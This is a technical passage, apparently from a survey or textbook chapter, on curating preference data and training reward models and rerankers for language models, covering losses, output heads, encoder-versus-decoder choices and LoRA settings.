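The benefit shrinks as the fine-tuning set grows, as it did for Askell and colleagues. Of the 18 benchmark subtasks, WorldPM lowered accuracy on one when fine-tuned on the smallest dataset, five on the middle one and seven on the largest. Most of these losses were under two points, and many were on safety or chat. The paper reports its headline gains of "5%" or "10%" in relative terms, so the 14% improvement in code is 8.5 percentage points.

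Training on votes on technical answers seems to prepare a model well for judging mathematics and code, but much less well for judging harm. A developer with 800,000 good pairs may not need these votes at all.

### Curating 40 million pairs

By 2025 there were dozens of public preference datasets. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on a pool of them, and it averaged 68.9 over seven benchmarks, while a model trained on the best single dataset averaged 69.4. They then collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, nearly all with prompts or responses written by language models, and looked for the good ones.

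The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. Language models noted each pair's task type, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good answer should contain. Annotators then checked a selection of pairs. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have an AI model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves. The pairs they verified formed the "gold" set.

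In each round, the team tested the current reward model on the gold set. For each wrong answer, they retrieved up to eight similar unverified pairs. For right answers, they retrieved fewer as the model's confidence rose, with four pairs at a probability of 0.55 for the correct choice and one at 0.9. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-verified examples in the prompt, and the team trained the reward model on these labels. With these examples to guide them, the language models' agreement with the gold labels rose to 93% on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones. These figures may be somewhat inflated because annotators had used AI tools to make the gold labels.

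The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without people. Language models relabelled only the pairs where the best reward model disagreed with the existing label. The team also trained a second reward model on human-verified pairs only. They used it to keep pairs whose original label matched the judgment of this model and of either the language models or the best reward model. About 26 million pairs remained.

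The team's experiments, on an earlier pool of 16 million pairs, strongly favour quality over quantity. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting data gave almost no improvement. After eight rounds of the first stage, average benchmark scores were:

- 72.2 with uncurated data
- 74.2 with filtering by language models and a reward model, but no human guidance
- 79.0 with the full method
- 83.0 with the full method plus rejected pairs whose labels the team had reversed

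An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1.8% of the curated pool, about 290,000 pairs, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. The team needed the whole curation process to find those pairs, so 290,000 pairs would not necessarily have been enough from the start.

Annotators labeled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for nine months, which comes to roughly 100,000 pairs, less than half a percent of the final dataset. The value of their work depended heavily on the information and tools they had. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when annotators also had descriptions of each pair, and to 3.2 when they could also use search engines and AI assistants.

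These results appear to conflict with WorldPM, which kept improving on many tests, though not subjective ones, as uncurated votes accumulated. The reason is probably that WorldPM's data was more consistent. Stack Exchange has one voting system and fairly strict moderation, while the Skywork pool mixed dozens of datasets with different standards for a good answer. Liu and colleagues mention early experiments in which mixing opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial features such as formatting.

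### Which labels are wrong?

All filtering depends on telling bad labels from unusual opinions. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a tool called Cleanlab to flag suspicious labels in five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, 3.6% in HelpSteer and 6.1% in UltraFeedback, but 39% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, which is based on Reddit votes.

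The last two figures are better read as measures of how hard each label is to predict than as literal error rates. If 48% of two-way labels were wrong, the dataset would be nearly useless, yet DialogRPT learned a good deal from Reddit votes. The method also scores each response separately, and a response that lost a comparison may still be good.

The paper's remedy, SelectiveRM, matches the reward model's predictions to only a chosen fraction of the data, leaving out the examples whose labels differ most from those of similar texts. It beat other methods for handling noisy labels in the researchers' tests, but it may also leave out minority preferences, because their labels differ from those of similar texts too.

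Wang and colleagues raise this objection after using an existing reward model to remove forum pairs whose votes contradicted its scores. Filtering raised RewardBench accuracy from 69.0 to 85.4 with Quora data, but only from 84.4 to 84.9 with Stack Exchange data. A new model trained only on removed Stack Exchange pairs scored about 16 to 20, meaning that it had learned nearly the reverse of the usual preferences. They argue that the removed votes are real preferences and that filtering just copies the reward model's preferences. But the experiment can't settle the question, because pairs chosen for contradicting a competent reward model would produce this result whether the voters were mistaken or merely had different preferences.

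Comparing the filter's decisions with human judgments is more informative. Liu and colleagues found that people agreed with 86% of the labels that their two reward models kept and with 92% of the reversals. When two older reward models were the filter, people agreed with 71% of the kept labels and 60% of the reversals, so a weak filter would have introduced many new errors.

CleanRM corrects for noise instead of removing examples. It uses a few trusted labels to estimate how likely each label is to be wrong, then adjusts the loss. If a "good" label has a 25% chance of being wrong, and so does a "bad" one, the corrected loss for a response labelled good is

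1.5 × (loss if good) − 0.5 × (loss if bad)

Over many examples, the effects of the wrong labels cancel out, and the average loss equals the loss on correct labels. This holds only if the estimated error rates are right. Those rates cannot be estimated from noisy labels alone, so the method also needs trusted labels.

Someone still has to decide which label to trust. That is easy in one of the paper's examples, where a user asks to move a meeting to 10 a.m. and one response says 2 p.m. In the second example, one response offers practical help and the other offers sympathy, and the researchers treat practical help as the true preference and a vote for sympathy as noise.

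## Choosing the pretrained model and the form of the output

Once the feedback is ready, a developer has to choose a pretrained model and decide how to read a judgement from it. The score head is one of four common ways to do this, all of which can start from the same pretrained model.

### Four outputs and their costs

| Output | What the model computes | What training changes | Cost of one judgement |
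|---|---|---|---|
| Score head | One number from the last vector | A new head, usually with the layers below it | One pass over the text |
| Label-token readout | Probabilities of a few label words | The existing layers | One pass over the text and a short question |
| Generative judge | A written verdict | The existing layers, or nothing | One pass, then one step per written token |
| Implicit reward | How much more likely tuning made the text | The existing layers | One pass through each of two models |

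A pass is one run of the network over a text, which processes all the tokens in parallel.

For a label-token readout, the developer puts a question such as "Is this a good response?" after the text. A softmax over just the logits, z, of "yes" and "no" gives

P(yes) = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)) = sigmoid(z_yes − z_no)

Each logit is the dot product of h with a token's vector u, so the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit is (u_yes − u_no)·h. A yes/no readout is therefore a score head whose w starts as u_yes − u_no. The readout can work without further training if the model is capable enough, while a new head needs training first. After training, the two behave alike. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that their main conclusions about score heads also held for rewards taken from the probability of "Yes".

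Ordinary words can be inconvenient labels because a long label takes several tokens. *Koa-decision* (Dai, Pentyala and colleagues, 2026), a system from Salesforce, reserves up to 500 new tokens that serve only as labels. The prompt describes what each label means, and training shuffles which token goes with which description, so the model has to use the descriptions. A company can then add or redefine a category by editing the prompt.

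A generative judge is slower because it writes its tokens one after another. Dai and colleagues timed their readout against prompted commercial models on routing 587 customer requests to the right department or tool. The readout took a median of 0.53 seconds, and the commercial models took 1.9 to 7.5 times as long. The readout was right on 85.5% of requests, compared with 87.7% for the best commercial model, a difference of 13 requests. Some of the speed advantage may come from model size, since the readout ran on a 20-billion-parameter model and the commercial developers don't publish the sizes of their models.

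An implicit reward comes from a model that still generates text. It compares the probability that the tuned model, π, gives a response with the probability from a reference model, π_ref, which is normally the model before tuning:

r = β × (log π(response | prompt) − log π_ref(response | prompt))

where β is a fixed constant. If the two log-probabilities are −42 and −45 and β is 0.1, the reward is 0.3. Subtracting the reference term removes much of the penalty for unusual wording that made perplexity such a poor ranker of Reddit replies. Razin and colleagues trace the idea to a 2023 paper by Rafailov and colleagues on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chat model directly on preference pairs by putting this r into the Bradley–Terry loss. Anyone who has tuned a chat model with DPO therefore already has a reward model.

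### Scoring texts one at a time, in pairs or in a list

The methods described so far score each text separately, which is called pointwise scoring. A developer can also put two texts in one prompt and ask the model which is better (pairwise scoring), or include a whole list and ask the model to rank it (listwise scoring). Putting the texts in one prompt makes it easier for the model to detect small differences, such as one wrong step in otherwise identical solutions.

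The compute needed for pairwise scoring grows quickly with the number of responses. Ten responses need ten pointwise passes, but they form 45 pairs. The results may also be circular (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), so the developer needs a rule for turning them into a ranking.

The order of the texts can affect the result too. In a decoder-only model, the vectors for the second response can draw on the first, but not the other way round, so swapping the responses changes the computation. Suppose a model gives A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and 52% when it comes second. Averaging gives 61%, but comparing every pair of ten candidates in both orders takes 90 runs instead of 45. Shuffling the order during training helps because position then doesn't predict the right answer. Averaging over every order is impractical for lists, since ten documents have about 3.6 million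 possible orders. A pointwise scorer avoids the problem because it processes each candidate separately.

Pointwise scorers can still learn from lists. In *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025), Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues trained rerankers from Google's Gemma 2 models on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages marked for relevance. For each query, the model scored one relevant passage and 35 others separately, and the loss was computed from a softmax over the 36 scores. As in training on pairs, only the loss combines the scores, so the model can score each passage alone at search time.

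### A score head against a written label

*Punching Above Their Weight* (Sood and Savelka, 2026) compared a score head with label generation on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Both methods were used to fine-tune Qwen3 models of four sizes with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The score-head model scored the question with each answer separately and was trained with a softmax over the scores. The label model read all the answers in one prompt and learned to produce the right letter, which was a single token, so this was in effect a label-token readout. The table shows the score-head model's gain over the label model in percentage points, with an asterisk where the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level.

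| Test | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | +2.5* | +1.5* | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| WinoGrande (filling a blank) | +3.0* | +0.7 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | +3.1* | +2.5* | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| SciQ (science) | +2.2* | +1.0 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | −0.4 | −0.1 | −1.4 | −1.4 |

The head helps the smallest model most, and by 4 billion parameters it makes no significant difference. Sood and Savelka suggest that small models have trouble connecting an answer's text to its letter. That seems plausible, but the model with the head also scored answers one at a time, while the letter model read them together. Some of the small models' gain may come from scoring answers separately rather than from the head.

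Sood and Savelka also trained a third version only to imitate correct answers, and ranked the options by the probability it gave them. At 1.7 billion parameters, it scored 66.8% on HellaSwag, compared with 90.8% for the version with the head, so training on the wrong answers as well is valuable.

A developer also has to read answers from the output the model was trained to use. When Sood and Savelka ignored the trained head and ranked the same model's answers by probability, its HellaSwag accuracy fell from 90.8% to 59.2%. Small details in how the answer is read also matter. Sood and Savelka cite work by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues in which accuracy changed by up to 11% depending on whether the space after "Answer:" was part of the same token as the answer letter.

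The evidence from patent classification is less clear. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026) compared a classification head with models that write the label, using two patent datasets. One dataset puts each patent in one of five categories, and the other, from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), lets a patent belong to several of 14. They measured F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels found, and saw no significant difference between the best head and the best label-writing model on either dataset (p = 0.24 and 0.51).

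Those tests compare a head on a 3-billion-parameter Llama with labels written by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, so they don't separate the effect of the output from the effect of the model. When both outputs used the same pretrained model, the head did better on three of five models with the single-label data and on two of five with the multi-label data. The head had a slight advantage because the researchers tried two LoRA settings for it and only one for the written labels.

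Yousefiramandi and Cooney ran four random seeds but based their significance tests on one. Four of the eight head runs with the 3-billion-parameter Llama failed to learn, three of them on the WIPO data, while all eight runs of the label-writing models they compared it with succeeded. Even successful runs of the same head configuration varied, scoring 0.785 on the WIPO data in one round of experiments and 0.858 in another. That gap is larger than most of the gaps between the two outputs. The study therefore can't show which output is more accurate, but it suggests checking a head on several seeds before relying on it.

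When a model writes its labels as text, its score can depend heavily on the format. With Mistral on the WIPO data, F1 was 0.262 when the model wrote letters, 0.277 when it wrote category names and 0.838 when it wrote a list in JSON, a standard data format. Much of this gap comes from answers that the researchers' program couldn't parse and counted as wrong. A head avoids this problem because it always returns a number for every category.

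Writing a short label was not much slower than using a head, because most of the computation went into reading the patent. On the single-label data, the 3-billion-parameter Llama classified 1.7 patents a second by writing labels and 1.9 with a head. Longer verdicts take longer to generate and are not necessarily better. When Yousefiramandi and Cooney asked four commercial models to reason briefly before giving the label, F1 fell in seven of eight comparisons. However, choosing a patent category takes little step-by-step reasoning, so this result may not apply to judges that check mathematical solutions.

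### Why implicit rewards depend on exact wording

Razin and colleagues trained score heads and implicit rewards from the same models, using the same preference pairs and Bradley–Terry loss. To explain why the results differ, they first analysed a simplified case in which only the last layer is trained.

With a score head, each training pair moves w a small step in the direction h_good − h_bad. The score of a new text therefore changes in proportion to

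h_new · (h_good − h_bad)

If the network maps a paraphrase of the good response to a similar vector, the paraphrase's score rises too, even if the two share no words.

The implicit reward, by contrast, doesn't learn to rank unseen tokens when the network is frozen and responses are one token long. For example, if the good response to a question is "Yes" and the bad one is "No", the vector h after the question is the same for both. The loss therefore depends only on (u_yes − u_no)·h, where u_yes and u_no are the output vectors for "Yes" and "No", and training changes only those two vectors. The output vectors for "Sure" and "Nope" don't change, so the gap between their rewards stays at zero, as it was before training. Razin and colleagues prove that accuracy on unseen tokens in this setting stays at exactly 50% however long training lasts.

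Longer responses can make the implicit reward worse than chance. Raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of others that would fit in the same place, often its synonyms. Lowering the probability of a rejected word likewise raises the probability of its synonyms. To test this, the researchers trained four small models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using a few fixed phrasings of each. Both kinds of reward model were perfect on those phrasings. On paraphrases, the score head was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time.

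They then trained six instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on real preference data, this time updating the whole network. The table gives average pairwise accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Score head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Reworded or translated chat | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1 | 97.2 |
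| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The score head was much better on familiar subjects in new wording, as the theory predicts. But after training on chat, the implicit reward was ten points better on mathematics and code. The theory doesn't explain this, and Razin and colleagues leave it as an open question. A developer who expects to use a reward model on new subjects should therefore test both the score head and the implicit reward.

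Other researchers had suggested that implicit rewards do worse because the model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this on the problem of finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. The model learned to judge routes without learning to generate them. Its implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, slightly more than the score head's 98.0%, but the model never generated a correct route.

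### Encoders can do more with fewer parameters

A decoder-only model can produce every output described so far, but classification and ranking don't require one. Bidirectional encoders such as BERT have no causal mask, so in "The bank was steep and muddy", an encoder can use "muddy" when it computes the vector for "bank". A decoder can't use words that come after "bank" in that vector, so it has to resolve the word's meaning at later positions.

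Comparisons of encoders and decoders usually involve models that also differ in training data and size. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Seq vs Seq* by training Ettin, a set of encoder-decoder pairs in which both models have the same data, layers and training schedule. The decoder in each pair learned to predict the next token, while the encoder learned to fill in hidden words. They also converted each decoder into an encoder by removing its causal mask and training it further on the encoder's task. For most model sizes, this further training used 50 billion tokens.

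The table gives accuracy on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and a search score on MS MARCO, which is higher when relevant passages rank nearer the top.

| Size | MNLI: encoder | MNLI: decoder | MNLI: converted | Search: encoder | Search: decoder | Search: converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | 89.2 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 40.0 | 37.7 | 39.5 |
| 400M | 91.3 | 88.2 | 87.6 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 41.4 |
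| 1B | 91.8 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 43.4 | 41.7 | 43.2 |

The 400-million-parameter encoder beats the 1-billion-parameter decoder on MNLI, 91.3 to 89.9. That comparison slightly favours the encoder, because the 1-billion-parameter models saw only a third as much training data, but encoders also beat decoders of the same size at every size. Converting a decoder to an encoder recovers most of the difference in search but none of it on MNLI. The search test measures first-stage search, in which the model turns queries and passages into separate vectors, so the gap may be different for rerankers.

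Small encoders can also judge preferences. Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, fine-tuned ModernBERT, a recent encoder, to take two responses together and fill in the blank in "The better option is choice [blank]". This worked better than adding a classification head. Three 400-million-parameter models, trained separately for chat, reasoning and safety, averaged 86.4% on RewardBench, compared with 91.0% for a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The small models were slightly ahead on reasoning (91.2% against 90.6%) and far behind on chat (78.8% against 89.7%).

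These results make the encoders look better than they are, because RewardBench normally has models score each response separately, whereas Pan's models compared the two. Each specialist also handled only one area, and a single model of the same size trained on all three averaged 75.6%. Pan suggests that large decoders do better on chat because their developers have already trained them on conversations. A round of training on conversations raised the encoder's chat score to 83.9%, which supports this explanation.

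Speed is the clearest reason to use an encoder. On the same graphics card, Yousefiramandi and Cooney's 150-million-parameter ModernBERT classified about 93 patents a second, roughly 50 times as many as the 3-billion-parameter Llama with a classification head. Its F1 on the single-label data was 0.852, compared with 0.860 for Llama. Training ModernBERT to copy Llama's probabilities gave an F1 of 0.845 on that dataset, no better than training it on the labels directly.

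### Removing the mask from a decoder

The main argument for starting from a decoder is that developers have trained far larger decoders than encoders. Weller and colleagues note that decoders with at least 7 billion parameters lead the public rankings for search and classification. They expect a 3-billion-parameter encoder would beat these decoders, but large encoders are scarce. Large decoders also have instruction tuning and a great deal of knowledge, which help them judge open-ended answers.

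A developer can give a large decoder two-way context by removing its causal mask during fine-tuning. This adds no parameters and, unlike Ettin's conversion, needs no extra stage of training.

Suganthan and colleagues tested Gemma 2 with and without the causal mask on GLUE, a collection of language tests that includes MNLI, reading the last token in both cases. Removing the mask raised the average score from 88.6 to 89.1 for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 90.4 to 90.9 for the 9-billion-parameter one. These gains are small, and some of the tests have few examples. On one test, the larger model's 2.5-point gain amounts to seven of 277 examples. For the smaller model, adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made a bigger difference than removing the mask. It raised the average from 87.2 to 89.4 with the mask removed.

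Removing the mask also makes other kinds of pooling more practical. Pooling turns the vectors at all positions into one vector. Last-token pooling keeps only the final vector, mean pooling averages them all, and attention pooling learns a weight for each. The table gives the average GLUE scores.

| Model | Mask | Last token | Mean | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Kept | 88.6 | 84.5 | 86.0 |
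| 2B | Removed | 89.1 | 89.4 | 89.0 |
| 9B | Kept | 90.4 | 87.5 | 88.4 |
| 9B | Removed | 90.9 | 89.7 | 90.7 |

With the mask in place, averaging mixes in early vectors that contain nothing about the rest of the text. How much this lowers accuracy depends on the task. For the 2-billion-parameter model, mean pooling made almost no difference when judging the sentiment of a single sentence (96.2 against 96.3), but on a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 86.6 to 61.0. Vectors from the first sentence can't reflect how it relates to the second. Mean pooling worked about as well as the last token for Yousefiramandi and Cooney, who kept the mask, probably because words throughout a patent indicate its subject.

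Rerankers already use this approach. On MS MARCO, Suganthan and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter reranker scored 0.446, compared with 0.436 for RankT5, an earlier reranker with 1.5 billion parameters. Each query scores one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if none is in the top ten, and the scores are averaged over all queries. NVIDIA sells a 500-million-parameter reranker cut down from Llama 3.2, which has no causal mask and uses mean pooling and a classification head. Adding it to a first-stage search raised the average share of relevant results found in the top five from 68.6% to 72.0% on four question-answering datasets.

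Keeping the causal mask saves computation in a reward model that scores many responses to one prompt. With the mask, the prompt's vectors don't depend on the response, so a system can process a long prompt once and reuse the result for every response instead of processing it again each time. Removing the mask from a reranker adds little computation, since search queries are short and each document is different.

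### Matching the output and model to the use

| Use | Output | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring many responses to one prompt | Score head, one response at a time | Large decoder with the mask kept |
| Reranking search results | Score head, one document at a time | Decoder with the mask removed, or an encoder if speed matters most |
| Sorting large volumes of text into fixed categories | Classification head | Encoder |
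| Sorting text into categories that often change | Label-token readout, with the categories described in the prompt | Instruction-tuned decoder |
| Giving verdicts with reasons for people to read | Generative judge | Large instruction-tuned decoder |
| Trying out a reward without training a new model | Implicit reward | A chat model already tuned with DPO, and its reference |

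## Training the ranker

Training a ranker involves scoring both responses in a pair, measuring how badly the scores fit the label, and adjusting the weights, then repeating this thousands of times. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) describes this process in unusual detail because it reports a reproduction of an OpenAI project that outsiders had found hard to copy. Its reward model ranks summaries of Reddit posts and was trained on 92,858 pairs in which a person had chosen the better summary.

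### One training step

1. **Format the text.** The program puts the subreddit, title and post into a fixed template that ends with "TL;DR:", then adds a summary. It does this once for each summary, so a pair becomes two texts.
2. **Mark the end.** It adds an end token to each text, then fills the shorter texts with padding tokens so that all of them have the same length.
3. **Score both texts.** The network processes the two texts with the same weights, and the score head turns the vector at each end token into a score.
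4. **Compute the loss.** The Bradley–Terry loss depends on the gap, which is the better summary's score minus the worse one's. The program averages the loss over a batch of 64 pairs.
5. **Update the weights.** The program works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight (the gradient). An optimiser then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, 0.000003 here, sets the size of the move.

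### How hard each pair pulls

With g for the gap, the loss is log(1 + exp(−g)). Differentiating it gives

d(loss)/dg = −exp(−g) / (1 + exp(−g)) = −(1 − sigmoid(g))

Because of the minus sign, widening the gap lowers the loss. The size of the gradient, 1 − sigmoid(g), is the probability the model gave to the outcome that did not happen.

| Gap | Probability given to the label | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
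| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | −0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | −0.12 |

A pair in the wrong order by 2 points produces a gradient about seven times as large as a pair in the right order by 2 points. Once the model orders most pairs correctly, the remaining errors drive most of the learning. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained WorldPM. Very early in training, the model was right on 82% of validation pairs where the better answer was longer, but only 57% of those where it was shorter. As the model trained on more data, the first figure stayed roughly level while the second kept rising.

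Mislabelled pairs also produce large gradients, because the loss treats a wrong label the same way as a wrong prediction. If the model correctly scores A 4 points above B but the label favours B, the gradient is −0.98, compared with −0.02 for a correct label, so one wrong label offsets about 55 right ones. If a share q of the labels on similar pairs is wrong, the score gap g settles where sigmoid(g) = 1 − q, which is about 2 with 12% wrong and about 1.1 with 25% wrong. Random errors therefore shrink the gaps but don't reverse the order. This is consistent with the modest drop in accuracy when *Beyond Binary Preferences* randomised half the labels, which made about a quarter of them wrong.

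The gap is not the only thing that matters. For the weights w of the score head, the full gradient is

−(1 − sigmoid(g)) × (h_good − h_bad)

If two solutions differ by a single wrong step, their vectors may be nearly the same. Training on the pair then hardly changes the weights, even when the model ranks the wrong solution higher. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai et al., 2025) compared pairs with similar score gaps and found that the gradient grew steadily with the distance between the vectors. Among the RewardBench categories, reasoning pairs had the closest vectors and the smallest gradients.

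Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the recent average distance divided by that pair's own distance. With 80,000 training pairs, it raised reasoning accuracy from 75.4% to 80.7% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and from 71.7% to 76.9% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama. The averages over all four categories rose by only 1.3 and 1.7 points. NormBT also gives more weight to pairs whose responses are about equally good, where the label is nearly random. It is therefore best suited to carefully checked data.

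### Losses for other kinds of feedback

If each response has its own label, such as "correct" or "incorrect", the developer doesn't need pairs and can use cross-entropy. The predicted probability of "correct" is sigmoid(z), where z is the head's output. The gradient with respect to z is sigmoid(z) − y, where y is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. This has the same form as the pairwise gradient, but the zero point is no longer arbitrary, because z = 0 now means a predicted probability of 50%.

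Lambert describes a version for solutions to problems that applies this loss at every token, always with the final outcome as the label. The model then estimates at each token whether the solution will turn out right. The labels are noisy because a correct first step is labeled "incorrect" if the solution goes wrong later. Process reward models avoid this by learning from a separate label for each step, which takes far more annotation.

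**One relevant document and several others.** Search data usually has one marked document per query, and Ma and colleagues trained RankLLaMA to pick it out of a group. Each input consists of "query:", the query, "document:", the document and an end token. The loss is

loss = −log( exp(s_rel) / (exp(s_rel) + sum of exp(s_other)) )

where s_rel is the relevant document's score.

The gradient pushes each irrelevant document's score down in proportion to the document's softmax probability. Suppose the relevant document scores 2.0, one hard negative scores 1.5 and fourteen easy negatives score −3 each. The hard negative has a probability of 0.36 and the easy ones about 0.004 each, so the hard negative receives 87% of the downward push.

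RankLLaMA therefore trains with 15 hard negatives per query. Ma and colleagues drew them from the top 200 results of RepLLaMA, their own first-stage search model, because those are the candidates the reranker has to sort in use. They started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 without instruction tuning and trained on about 500,000 examples with a batch size of 128. On MS MARCO, reranking RepLLaMA's results raised the score from 0.412 to 0.449, on a scale where 1 means the relevant passage always comes first.

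**Graded preferences.** Annotators sometimes record how much better a response is. There are two common ways to use this strength, m:

margin loss = −log sigmoid(g − m)

scaled loss = −m × log sigmoid(g)

Meta used the margin loss for Llama 2. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compares the two losses with the plain one at several gaps. For a strong preference (m = 3), they are:

| Gap | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
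|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

At a gap of 3, the model ranks the pair correctly and confidently, but the margin loss is as high as the plain loss for a pure guess. *HelpSteer2-Preference* warns that such a high loss can push the model away from predictions that are already correct. The scaled loss puts most of its weight on pairs with a strong preference that the model ranks in the wrong order. It may also be less affected by labelling errors, since annotators make more of their mistakes on slight preferences.

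*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses the scaled loss for a 70-billion-parameter reward model because of those earlier results. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries weights of 1, 3 and 10, with 10 for a good response against a bad one, where a wrong label counts ten times as much as it would at a weight of 1.

Independent evidence that the margin loss or the scaled loss improves on the plain loss is weak. Xie and colleagues tested all three on the same 80,000 pairs. On RewardBench, the plain loss averaged 72.3 with Gemma and 75.2 with Llama, the scaled loss 72.5 and 74.8, and the margin loss 71.2 and 74.2. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted to noisy strength ratings. The plain loss is a sensible default, and the scaled loss is worth testing when annotators have graded strength carefully.

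*Beyond Binary Preferences* raises the more basic objection that neither loss follows from any account of how people choose a grade, so the values of m are arbitrary. It proposes ordinal regression instead, in which the model learns the scores together with cut-off points along the gap, such as where "slightly better" turns into "much better".

Another option is to use soft labels, where the developer sets a target probability q for each pair. The gradient becomes sigmoid(g) − q, so the gap g settles where sigmoid(g) = q. A target of 0.95 gives a gap of about 2.9, and 0.65 gives about 0.6. Soft labels can also handle ties. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an OpenAI model that answers questions by browsing the web, treats a tie as a 50% label, which pulls the two scores together.

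### Why one prompt's comparisons share a batch

Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. If a developer scatters those pairs through the dataset, the model trains on every response eight separate times in a single pass, which is much like making eight passes over the data. This explains the overfitting that led the InstructGPT team to keep each prompt's pairs in the same batch. The model then scores the nine responses once, and the 36 pairwise losses computed from those scores go into one update. This also takes less compute, since scoring each pair separately would take 72 runs of the model instead of nine. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a batch of 64 prompts could contain up to 2,304 comparisons.

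Another solution is to use fewer pairs. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), each scientist rated five hypotheses, which would give up to ten pairs, but the researchers left out some of these pairs to prevent overfitting. They compared only hypotheses that the same scientist had rated, so it didn't matter if some scientists were more generous than others.

### Why one or two passes are usual

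Lambert says the most common practice is to train for one pass over the data. The InstructGPT team found that their reward model quickly overfitted when trained for several passes, and its validation loss clearly rose. But *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports that accuracy on held-out pairs did not fall significantly even after five passes.

These findings may not conflict, because loss and accuracy measure different things. Suppose a model ranks a validation pair in the wrong order, with a score gap of −1 and a loss of 1.31. If further training doubles all its scores, the gap becomes −2 and the loss rises to 2.13, but the model still ranks the same pairs correctly. An overfitted ranker can therefore become badly overconfident before its accuracy suffers. This overconfidence matters little when the ranker is only used to pick the best of several responses, but it is a serious problem if someone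 reads the gaps as probabilities.

The number of passes also depends on how much data there is. Wang and colleagues made a single pass over their 15 million forum pairs. When they fine-tuned on smaller preference sets, they made at least two and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. The models in *A Long Way to Go* usually needed one or two passes before accuracy stopped improving.

### Low-rank adapters

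Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the network, and the usual optimiser, AdamW, stores two extra numbers for each weight it trains. For a model with billions of parameters, this takes a great deal of memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces it by freezing each chosen weight matrix W and adding a product of two thin matrices:

new W = W + (α / r) × B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank r of 32, B has 4,096 rows and 32 columns, and A has 32 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. The constant α scales the product BA. B normally starts at zero, so the model begins training unchanged. After training, a developer can add the scaled product to W so that the adapters don't slow the ranker down. The score head is new, so the developer has to train it in full and save it with the adapters.

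Ma and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on RepLLaMA, the first-stage search model. Full fine-tuning scored 5.8 points higher on the training queries (46.6 against 40.8), but only 0.4 points higher on the development queries. On two other test sets, which have more detailed human judgments but only 43 and 54 queries, LoRA scored 1.5 and 2.2 points higher. They concluded that full fine-tuning had probably overfitted, and used LoRA for the reranker, RankLLaMA, as well, although the comparison didn't include it. LoRA's memory savings are a better-established reason to use it than any gain in accuracy.

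### Published settings compared

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion), using LoRA with a rank of 32 and an α of 64. The table compares their run on the Skywork preference data with two others.

| | Huang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Christian and colleagues |
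|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 92,858 | About 15 million | About 77,000 |
| Pairs per update | 64 | 10,000 | 16 |
| Learning rate | 0.000003 | 0.000003 | 0.00001 |
| Passes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Updates | About 1,450 | 1,536 | About 9,600 |

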